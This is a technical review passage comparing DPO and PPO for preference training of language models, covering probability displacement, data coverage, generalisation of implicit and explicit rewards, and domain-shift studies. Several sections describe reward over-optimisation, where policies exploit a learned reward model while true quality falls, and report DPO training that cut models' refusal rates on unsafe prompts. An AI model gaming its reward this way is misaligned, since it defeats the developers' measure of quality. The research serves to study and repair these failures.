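A high centred hidden embedding similarity between the two responses in a preference pair predicts more displacement, meaning a larger drop in the probability of the preferred response during training. Models trained on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback always lost more probability on the preferred responses when the group had a higher score. A measure based on the number of edits separating the two responses did not predict this loss.

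The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts, labelled refusals as better, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the training mostly favoured one refusal over another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Each model wrote its own pairs, so sampling them from the model once, before training, is not enough to prevent the problem.

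*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar course of events: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing that response, and probability disperses to unseen responses. The paper points out that the loss's gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability is $\pi(y_w\mid x)/\pi(y_l\mid x)$ times as large as its gradient with respect to the preferred response's probability. If the preferred response has a probability of 10% and the rejected one 0.1%, the ratio is 100.

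This argument is weaker than it looks, because the imbalance comes from taking the gradients with respect to probabilities. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are equal and opposite. The fall in the preferred response's probability must therefore come from what the two responses share, such as common tokens, which Yan and colleagues also mention.

In a toy experiment using a small network with four prompts and ten responses, the preferred responses first became more likely, then less likely, while the unseen ones gained probability. The effect was milder when the initial policy already gave both responses in a preference pair a fairly high probability, as it would if it had written them. Explicit reward models don't have this problem in the same form, because their scores needn't sum to 1, so lowering one doesn't force another up.

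### When falling probabilities are harmless

Some decline in the probability of the stored responses is normal. If developers first fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, as the original DPO paper suggests for public data sets, those responses resemble samples from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) note that the average log-ratio on such samples is minus a KL divergence, so it becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. In the earlier example, the ideal policy changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 50%, 30% and 20% to 78%, 17% and 4%, and the average log-ratio over the reference policy's responses is −0.25.

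Generalisation can also move probability to a better response that nobody judged. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose rewards depend on two shared features, with the second response halfway between the others. Labels on the first two are enough to work out the weight of each feature, and so the third response's reward. As printed, the example makes the third response the worst, but swapping the two feature weights gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, which fits the paper's argument. With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, both labelled responses should then become less likely, and the unseen third response should rise from 33% to 99%.

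In a simulation with 100 responses, 50 of which appeared in the preference data, both DPO and an on-policy method lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised the probability of the best response not in the data.

### How much coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues also compare how much coverage DPO and RLHF need. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that true rewards are bounded, and that the stored responses come from the reference policy. When both methods learn rewards with an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on those responses, a policy's total shortfall on the shared objective is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$.

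DPO requires $C$ to cover every possible policy, a condition called *global coverage*, while RLHF only requires it to cover policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

Their argument for DPO again uses three responses, and the reference policy assigns zero probability to the third. If $\beta=0.1$ and the implicit rewards of the first two are only 0.01 too low, the third gets the remaining 9.5% of the probability. The KL divergence is then infinite because, as in Xu and colleagues' example, the reference probability is zero. If it were one in a million, the third response would add only about 0.11 to the KL penalty, and the damage would depend mostly on how bad that response was.

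If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, RLHF's optimal policy can move only a limited distance from the reference policy. DPO lacks this limit because nothing bounds its implicit reward for a response outside the data. RLHF's optimal policy must do at least as well on the learned objective as the reference policy, and moving away from the reference can raise the average score by at most $2R$, so the KL divergence cannot exceed $2R/\beta$. The formula for the optimum also implies that no response can become more than $e^{2R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 485 million. The limit is loose, but it still keeps a response with a reference probability of $10^{-30}$ below $10^{-21}$.

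PPO can limit how far the policy drifts from the reference model on unseen responses because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. If the policy starts giving an unseen response 90% of the time, that response will make up about 90% of the next batch, and each copy will incur the penalty. DPO computes log-ratios only for responses in the preference data, so the same change may leave its loss unchanged.

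Song and colleagues tested this by adding only the missing penalty to DPO. Their method, *hybrid preference optimisation* (HyPO), trains on stored pairs like DPO but also estimates the KL divergence from unlabelled samples of the current policy. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons and DPO 44.4%. HyPO's KL divergence was 49, compared with 69 for DPO. HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO, so the penalty probably explains only part of PPO's advantage.

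### Distribution shift in safety training

Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a data set with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, to study the mismatch between a model and its preference data. They treated the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction data set, and used separate models to score the results. They measured helpfulness relative to the model released with SafeRLHF.

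| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
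| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the rise from 55.4% to 71.8% to a smaller distribution shift. That is plausible, but the extra fine-tuning also taught the model to give safe answers directly. Iterative DPO also made two changes at once, using fresh responses and labelling them with a learned reward model.

Filtering out pairs raised the safety rate by 24 points without adding any new responses, which suggests that coverage wasn't the only problem. The removed pairs each contained two responses of the same kind, the type that Razin and colleagues found most likely to cause displacement. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but remained much less helpful. PPO also did well without the extra fine-tuning, which raised its safety rate only to 99.6%.

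### Both methods over-optimise

Reward models also make mistakes on unseen responses, and PPO actively searches for responses with high scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the consequences using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against those. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. For PPO, the gold score followed

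$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. It peaks at $\log d=a/b-1$. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

These results also qualify the case for the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty scored no higher than policies trained without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. The penalty may limit how far PPO moves from its starting policy without improving the policy it reaches at that distance.

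Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with DPO, IPO and a third offline method, SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. The formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well. Models trained with a weak KL constraint often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO was less prone to decline, and the smallest model declined most. For DPO, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted which model would write the best summaries.

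These two papers do not show whether DPO or PPO over-optimises less. They used different models and measures of quality, and neither compared the two methods directly.

The amount of preference data limits both. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper bound on the improvement over the reference policy:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

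Here $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $p$ the chance that a given response suits a given prompt, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true rewards. The bound holds for any policy learned from the comparisons, even when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.001$, allowing a KL divergence above 6.4 does not raise the bound. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the data-dependent part of the bound by only 17%.

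The proof treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so a label on one response provides no information about similar ones. This assumption is too pessimistic for a language model. But in experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

### Repairs

The simplest repair is to choose pairs whose two responses differ more. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This prevented the fall in refusals and worked better than the common remedy of adding a supervised term that raises the preferred response's probability.

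The weight of that supervised term is hard to set. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) calculate that at common settings the term pushes the preferred response up at least ten times as hard as DPO's own loss does. Their alternative, *bounded DPO*, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities, which limits the benefit of driving the current probability towards zero. If the data contain a single pair and the loss falls at every step, an equal mixture keeps the preferred response's probability from falling below half its reference value.

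*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) traces over-optimisation in both DPO and RLHF to a lack of pessimism. Both methods treat an estimated reward as certain, so they may choose a response whose estimate is slightly higher but much less reliable. The paper's method, PEPO, trains several DPO policies on separate parts of the data and gives each response the lowest probability any of them assigns, after some rescaling. If one policy gives an unseen response 60% and another gives it 1%, PEPO stays close to 1%.

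For a finite set of prompts and responses with Bradley-Terry preferences, PEPO can provably compete with any policy whose usual responses the data cover well. Unlike global coverage, this condition doesn't require data on responses that a good policy would never write. Two earlier repairs, DPO with a supervised term and $\chi^2$PO, have similar guarantees but require knowledge of how the stored responses were generated, which developers often lack. $\chi^2$PO uses a penalty that grows much faster than the KL penalty when a response becomes far more likely than before.

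In chat experiments, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not produce its best version. The table gives each repair's win rate at its best point.

| Model | PEPO | $\chi^2$PO | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
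| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

PEPO runs two or three policies to generate each response, so it generates more slowly than DPO. It also relies on the policies disagreeing about unseen responses. They all start from the same model, so its embeddings could shift probability from "No" to "Yes" in every one of them, and taking the lowest value would then not help much.

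## Which method does better on unfamiliar prompts and subjects?

A model trained on preferences about Reddit posts may later have to summarise news articles, and a chatbot trained on everyday questions will receive some about code. In these cases the prompts, not just the responses, are out-of-distribution. Researchers have compared DPO and PPO under such shifts in two ways. Some measure how well the learned reward ranks responses written by other people or models, comparing DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model. Others train a policy and judge the responses it writes. The two measurements can favour different methods, because a model may rank responses well and still write poor ones.

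### How well the rewards rank responses

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy, or how often a reward scores the preferred response above the other. They trained both kinds of reward on one of three sets of chat preferences, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same set and on five other data sets. They repeated this with three language models of 2 and 7 billion parameters.

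On familiar data, neither kind of reward had an advantage, and the explicit one was more accurate in 52% of runs. On the other data sets it was more accurate in over 90% of runs. The implicit reward was 3 percentage points behind on average and 7 at most. Averaging over the nine combinations of model and training set gives these figures:

| Reward | Familiar data | Other data sets |
|---|---|---|
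| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit | 76.7% | 63.5% |

Changing the data set therefore costs either kind of reward at least 10 points, while the choice between them is worth about 3.

These data sets differ in prompts, responses and annotators, so Lin and colleagues also ran a narrower test. They trained rewards on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same group of labellers judged both sets. The explicit reward was again more accurate, as it was when the prompts stayed the same and a different model wrote the responses.

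The explicit reward does not always do better. On the reasoning section of RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback scored 83% with the explicit reward and 72% with the implicit one. When the training data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, the explicit reward scored 62% and the implicit one 74%.

### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

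The Bradley-Terry model can't explain the difference, because both kinds of reward use it. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, on the same data and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The two differed only in how they computed the score. An explicit reward model applies one linear formula to the network's final hidden state, the list of numbers that summarises the text so far, while the implicit reward depends on the probability of every token.

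To see what this changes, Razin and colleagues ask how one training step on a preference pair affects the score of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They assume that the hidden states stay fixed and only the last layer learns. For an explicit reward model, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\;h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $h$ is the hidden state after reading a response, and $g$ is the probability that the current model assigns to the wrong label. The score rises if the new response's hidden state is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. Hidden states tend to reflect meaning, so a response with the same meaning in different words should benefit too.

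For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the hidden states before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient

$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-p'(a)-p(b)+\sum_v p(v)\,p'(v).$$

Here $a$ is the token in the new response and $b$ is the token in the training response. The model's next-token probabilities are $p$ at the position of $a$ and $p'$ at the position of $b$. Contributions from the preferred response have a positive sign, and those from the rejected response have a negative sign.

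Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" half the time and "Sure" half the time, and training teaches it to prefer "Yes" to "No". The coefficient between "Yes" and itself is $1-0.5-0.5+0.5=0.5$, so the reward of "Yes" rises. The coefficient between "Sure" and "Yes" is $0-0.5-0.5+0.5=-0.5$, so the reward of "Sure" falls, although it means the same thing. The contributions from "No" are zero because the model never writes it. Because "Yes" and "Sure" share the same probability, raising one lowers the other, and this effect is strongest between words that could replace each other.

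Razin and colleagues prove a stronger result for one-token responses, where DPO changes only the output vectors of tokens that appear in the preference data. If "Sure" and "Nope" never appear in that data, their vectors don't change, the gap between their implicit rewards stays at zero, and accuracy on that pair is 50% however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if their hidden states resemble those of "Yes" and "No".

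A controlled experiment with longer responses and fully trainable networks produced an even larger difference. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. The explicit reward models and the implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly, even on prompts they had not seen in training. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

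The difference was smaller on ordinary preference data. The next table shows averages over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. RewardMATH is a data set of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | the same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
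| UltraFeedback | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward did better when the wording changed, as the theory predicts. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit reward scored 10 points higher. The theory predicts only that the explicit reward should lose its advantage in this case, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why the implicit reward did better. The last row shows little about either reward, since both scored close to chance.

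The result on mathematics and code is hard to reconcile with the 83% and 72% that Lin and colleagues found on reasoning questions after training on the same data set. The two studies used partly different tests and models. Their implicit rewards also differed in quality on familiar data, where the gap to the explicit reward was 3 points for the 2-billion-parameter model in the earlier study and averaged 11 points in the later one. Training settings may therefore matter as much as the type of reward. There is good evidence that the implicit reward handles new wording worse, but it is unclear which type of reward handles a new subject better.

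### Explanations that failed

Razin and colleagues prove that DPO can learn to rank good responses above bad ones without learning to generate good ones, contrary to a common explanation for the implicit reward's lower accuracy. An implicit reward can place every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy may still need about 45 million attempts per success, even though its implicit reward is perfectly accurate.

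An experiment confirmed this using routes through a network that visit each point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. After training on correct and incorrect routes, the implicit reward picked the correct one in 99.3% of test pairs and the explicit reward in 98.0%. However, the policy behind the implicit reward wrote no correct routes.

This means that the argument by Swamy and colleagues that judging is easier than writing can't explain why implicit rewards rank other models' responses less accurately. Their argument concerns the quality of policies, and RLHF could still produce better policies for the reason they give.

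The implicit reward uses the hidden states at every token, while the explicit reward uses only the last token's, but training explicit reward models on all of the hidden states did not account for the gap. Neither did removing the reference policy from the implicit reward.

### How a reward's generalisation reaches the policy

Even if an explicit reward model handles new prompts better, a PPO-trained policy does not necessarily benefit, because the policy answers users without the reward model. The reward model can help only during training, by scoring responses to prompts that nobody has labelled. DPO in its original form cannot use such prompts.

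*Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li, Xu and Yu, 2023) tested how much unlabelled prompts help. It used simulated problems called contextual bandits, in which a policy sees a situation, which stands for the prompt, and chooses one action, which stands for the response. It compared DPO with two versions of reinforcement learning that used an explicit reward model. One version used only the labelled prompts, and the other added unlabelled ones. The table shows how far each policy's average reward fell below that of the best possible policy.

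| Problem | DPO | Reward model, labelled prompts | Reward model, extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, policy and reward model share features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

In the neural problem, the reward model was trained on 50 preference pairs, and the last column used 500 extra prompts. Using only 100 gave almost all of the benefit, with a shortfall of 0.197. Extra prompts contain no information about preferences, but they help because the policy and the reward model extrapolate differently from the same labels, and training on more prompts makes the policy match the reward model's extrapolation. In the linear problems, which used 20 pairs and 200 extra prompts, most of the gain came from scoring every possible action on the labelled prompts, and the extra prompts added little.

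Li and colleagues also derive error bounds that include an additional term for DPO, because it trains only on the stored responses. Their analysis treats DPO as maximising a learned reward over those responses, which is not quite what its loss does, so the experiments are the better evidence. However, the extra prompts in the experiments came from the same distribution as the test prompts, so the reward model never had to score responses on a new subject. If it had scored such responses inaccurately, training on the extra prompts would have passed those errors on to the policy.

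Lin and colleagues offer some evidence from a real language model. They ran two rounds of iterative DPO on prompts that were not in the reward's training data, and labelled the new responses with either the explicit or the implicit reward. The initial DPO policy had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. Labelling with the explicit reward raised it to 13.9%, and labelling with the implicit reward raised it to 11.1%. Both runs used the same training loss, so the difference probably came from better labels. But AlpacaEval is a general chat benchmark, and the experiment used only one 2-billion-parameter model.

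### The first test on news articles

The original DPO paper includes a small test of the policies themselves. The researchers trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts, once with DPO and once with PPO. They then had both policies summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training. GPT-4 compared each summary with the one published alongside the article.

| Method | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.25 |
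|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 26% | 23% |

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the win rates on the Reddit posts were about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO. DPO's lead grew from 4 points on those posts to 10 on the unfamiliar articles. PPO had also trained on additional unlabelled Reddit prompts, which should have helped it if the results from the simulated problems applied here.

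The researchers called this initial evidence that DPO policies generalise about as well as PPO policies. That modest conclusion seems right for a test of one model on one new kind of text. The growth of the lead is also less informative than it looks, because the published news summaries may be harder to beat than the Reddit ones.

### A larger test with three changes of subject

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) repeated the move from Reddit posts to news and added two others, from engineering questions to cooking questions and from harmful requests about cybercrime to harmful requests about violence. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B with five preference methods, including DPO, PPO and GRPO. GPT-5-nano compared the summaries and answers with human-written ones, and an OpenAI moderation tool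 checked the responses to harmful requests.

They also tried several ways of adapting a model to the new subject. The first two use supervised fine-tuning on news summaries, alone or mixed with Reddit summaries, before preference training on the Reddit data. The last uses a larger "teacher" model, Llama 3.3 70B, to write news summaries, and treats each one as preferred to the original summary. The table gives win rates on news articles. DPO has two figures in the first row because the researchers ran it with and without supervised fine-tuning beforehand.

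| Training data | Llama, DPO | Llama, PPO | OLMo, DPO | OLMo, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 58.1% or 38.3% | 59.7% | 41.7% or 40.1% | 41.7% |
| Fine-tuning on news, Reddit preferences | 56.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% | 43.0% |
| Fine-tuning on both, Reddit preferences | 68.5% | 58.1% | 66.9% | 42.9% |
| Teacher-written news preferences | 78.5% | 61.4% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods such as DPO are very brittle when the subject changes. Their main evidence is the drop in win rate. The better Llama model trained with DPO on Reddit data fell by 32 points, from 89.9% on Reddit posts to about 58% on news, while GRPO fell by only 4 points, from 62.6% to 58.8%. But the DPO model started much higher and finished level with GRPO and PPO, so the smaller drop is no reason to prefer GRPO for summarising news. The weaker DPO run is better evidence of brittleness,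 since its win rate on news was 38.3%, more than 20 points below PPO's.

Supervised fine-tuning alone gave Llama a win rate of about 60% on Reddit posts and 36% on news. After PPO, its win rate was 44% on Reddit, slightly lower than before any training, and 60% on news. This is odd because PPO maximised a reward fitted to Reddit preferences, which should not make Reddit summaries worse and news summaries better. PPO may have changed something incidental, such as the length or style of the summaries, that happened to suit news. GRPO did not have this problem although its reward also came from Reddit preferences, so PPO's settings are a more likely cause than its reward model.

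DPO failed similarly with OLMo. When trained only on Reddit data, it had a 41% win rate on Reddit posts, no better than the untrained model. Adding news summaries to the fine-tuning stage raised the win rate to 88%. OLMo's scores in the first row are nearly equal because neither method had learned much.

The cooking questions do not show a clear difference between the methods either. After training on engineering questions, Llama won 61% to 62% of comparisons when trained with DPO and 58% when trained with PPO, but it had won 61% before any training. For OLMo, all the figures were between 57% and 58%. The judge also missed some failures. One DPO model, asked whether vegetables under a roasting turkey add flavour, mostly explained how they prevent smoke and fires. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers that sounded like engineering, the win rates of models trained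 only on the engineering data fell by 3 to 4 points.

PPO barely changed OLMo's responses to harmful requests when the preferences came from the cybercrime data. With either kind of adapted fine-tuning, about 37% of its responses to requests about cybercrime and 49% of those to requests about violence were safe, compared with 36% and 48% for the untrained model. GRPO reached 99.8% and 96.0% with teacher-written data, so reinforcement learning could solve the task when the data and settings suited it.

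### Adaptation matters more than the method

The largest gains in these experiments came from training data about the new subject. With teacher-written summaries of news articles, DPO's win rate on news rose to 78.5% for Llama. GRPO scored 80.2% on the same data, and supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's summaries scored 83.4%, so preference training added nothing for this model. With a tenth of the data, DPO still reached 77.1%. The teacher's general quality explains only part of the gain, since DPO scored 62.9% on news when the teacher summarised Reddit posts instead.

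The teacher's data also made the DPO model's summaries less varied. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each article and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means they are identical. With Reddit data only, DPO scored 0.24 and PPO 0.21. With the teacher's data, DPO scored 0.07 and PPO 0.22. About 10% of the DPO model's summaries followed the teacher's template, beginning "The article discusses" whatever the article was about, and the judge did not penalise this.

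Karouzos and colleagues say that reinforcement learning preserves diversity and suggest exploration as the reason. Their results support the claim about diversity for PPO when the data came from the teacher, but with Reddit data alone, PPO's summaries were slightly less varied than DPO's.

### Facts and safety

A single win rate can hide differences of this kind. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) separately scored factual accuracy, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity, which here means offering a constructive alternative when refusing a harmful request. They trained the original LLaMA 7B on a mixture of instructions and safety data, and started PPO and DPO from the same fine-tuned model. The unfamiliar tests included new instructions, tasks with several steps, Reddit summaries and two new sets of harmful requests.

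Janiak and colleagues found the methods about equally accurate on familiar instructions. On unfamiliar ones, DPO was among the most accurate, along with KTO, a variant that learns from single responses marked as good or bad. PPO and DPO were the two safest methods, and PPO had the best balance of conciseness and proactivity. The main judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, agreed with human annotators 98% of the time on safety and 78% on factual accuracy, so its safety ratings are more reliable than the accuracy ratings that favoured DPO.

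### Why the results disagree

| Study | Policy model | Judge | Result on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO paper | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | GPT-4 | DPO better |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B | GPT-5-nano, moderation tool | level or PPO better without adaptation, DPO usually better with it |
| Janiak and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | DPO better on facts, both strong on safety |

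These studies don't support a general claim that either method does better on unfamiliar subjects. DPO does better somewhat more often, which is surprising because explicit reward models usually rank unfamiliar responses more accurately. But the comparisons depend heavily on how well each PPO run went.

Tuning is probably the largest difference between the studies. Karouzos and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high for DPO as for PPO, and trained small adapters instead of the full models. Those choices may be reasonable for each method, but a PPO run that gets worse on the subject it was trained on is weak evidence of how PPO generalises. The quality of the reward model also matters, and the studies trained theirs on different data, from Reddit summaries alone to a mixture of instructions and safety examples.

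Sampling temperature could also affect which method ranks higher. The original DPO paper used temperatures of 0 and 0.25 on news articles, and found that PPO's quality on Reddit posts fell sharply at higher temperatures. Karouzos and colleagues used 0.7, and Janiak and colleagues used 1.0 in their main comparisons. The judges also had different instructions, and a judge that rewards longer or more detailed answers could favour either method, depending on which policy has learned to write that way. Model size is less likely to explain the disagreement, since all the policies had between 6 and 8 billion parameters, though nobody has shown that the results hold for much larger models.

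None of the three studies tests the advantage that the simulated problems suggest PPO has. A test would train a reward model on preferences from one subject, run PPO on unlabelled prompts from another, and compare the result with DPO trained on the same preferences. In the original DPO paper, PPO's extra prompts were also Reddit posts. Karouzos and colleagues ran PPO on news articles, but only after the teacher had supplied new preferences for them, which DPO could also use.

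## How do the two compare in training experiments, and what explains the gap?

Early comparisons mostly favoured PPO on prompts similar to the training prompts. The training setups they compared differed in several ways at once, so the results couldn't show why PPO did better. Later experiments that change fewer things at a time suggest that using fresh responses from the model being trained matters more than the loss function, although some recent results show no gap between the two methods.

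### PPO's lead in the early comparisons

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on chat and programming. For chat, they trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a set of 170,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers beat DPO's 42% of the time, lost 30% and tied the rest. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%. Both PPO and DPO use the Bradley-Terry model here, so we can learn little about the assumption from these results.

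The gap was much larger on competitive programming. For CodeContests, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, checked them on public tests and submitted ten to hidden tests. For APPS, a problem counts as solved if one of five programs works. These are the results for Code Llama 34B:

| Training | CodeContests | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.2% | 38.6% | 3.9% |
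| DPO | 0.0% | not run | not run |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% | 34.2% | 3.7% |
| PPO | 22.4% | 44.4% | 9.1% |

The Bradley-Terry model is a plausible cause of the gap between DPO and PPO on APPS, because only DPO's loss contained it. PPO's reward was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, so PPO needed no preference model. The preferences conflict with the Bradley-Terry model only in being certain, which makes DPO's ideal reward gap infinite. A correct program always beats an incorrect one, so there are no cycles or conflicting annotators, and a single score can put the programs in the right order.

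The training responses may also explain part of the gap. On CodeContests, DPO trained the model on correct and incorrect programs from the data set, and after one pass through them the model wrote meaningless fragments. Iterative DPO on APPS sampled five programs per problem but used a solution from the data set whenever all five failed, so some of its pairs were still off-policy. PPO did not always help either. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, it solved 29.4% of introductory problems, against 30.0% for SFT alone.

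PPO's lead on code also depended on three settings. The first is advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages in each batch to a common mean and spread. The second is a batch size well above the initial 64. The third lets the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy, using a moving average of its parameters. Xu and colleagues added them one at a time:

| Version of PPO | Chat reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
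|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| Also with large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| Also with a moving reference policy | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Basic PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model it started from, and far fewer than iterative DPO. A comparison using only basic PPO would therefore have favoured DPO for code. The chat results hardly changed, and even basic PPO scored well above DPO's 0.611. The moving reference policy also changes the objective, because the KL penalty no longer measures distance from a fixed starting point.

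*Unpacking DPO and PPO* tested the effects of preference data, algorithm, reward model and prompts separately. With the same starting model and preference data, PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general tasks. Better preference data made a larger difference, with gains of up to 8 points in instruction following and truthfulness. The best data were synthetic and varied, with separate ratings for different aspects of each response. Larger reward models raised mathematics scores by up to 5 points but had little effect on other scores, and extra prompts helped mainly when they matched the target subject.

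That paper compares the two algorithms on the same stored data, but PPO also generates its own responses during training and uses a separate reward model. The comparison therefore shows that PPO as a whole has a modest advantage, but not which part of it produces that advantage.

### The same loss, with stored or fresh responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss, IPO, for online and offline training. IPO doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model. Instead of human judges, the researchers used an 11-billion-parameter model to relabel four data sets on summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. They trained the offline policy directly on those labels. For the online policy, they trained a preference model on the same labels and used it to compare pairs of responses that the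 policy generated during training.

The online policies generally won more often at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and they reached a higher peak win rate on all four data sets. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so weak tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap. The preference models read both responses together and didn't have to score each one separately, so the gap appeared even though neither the loss nor the labels assumed the Bradley-Terry model.

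This comparison changes both the source of the responses and the source of their labels. To separate those changes, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and used them for offline training. The offline policy then had the same responses and labels as the online one, but in a different order. Its results barely improved, except on general chat. Shuffling did harm only when it was heavy.

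Poor coverage in the stored data can't explain this result, since the shuffled data covered exactly what the online policy had seen. It seems to matter that each response resembles what the policy would write at that point in training. The evidence is less clear for larger policies. When the researchers increased the policy's size from 770 million parameters to as many as 11 billion, training on shuffled data came closer to online training on two of three data sets. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap in larger policies.

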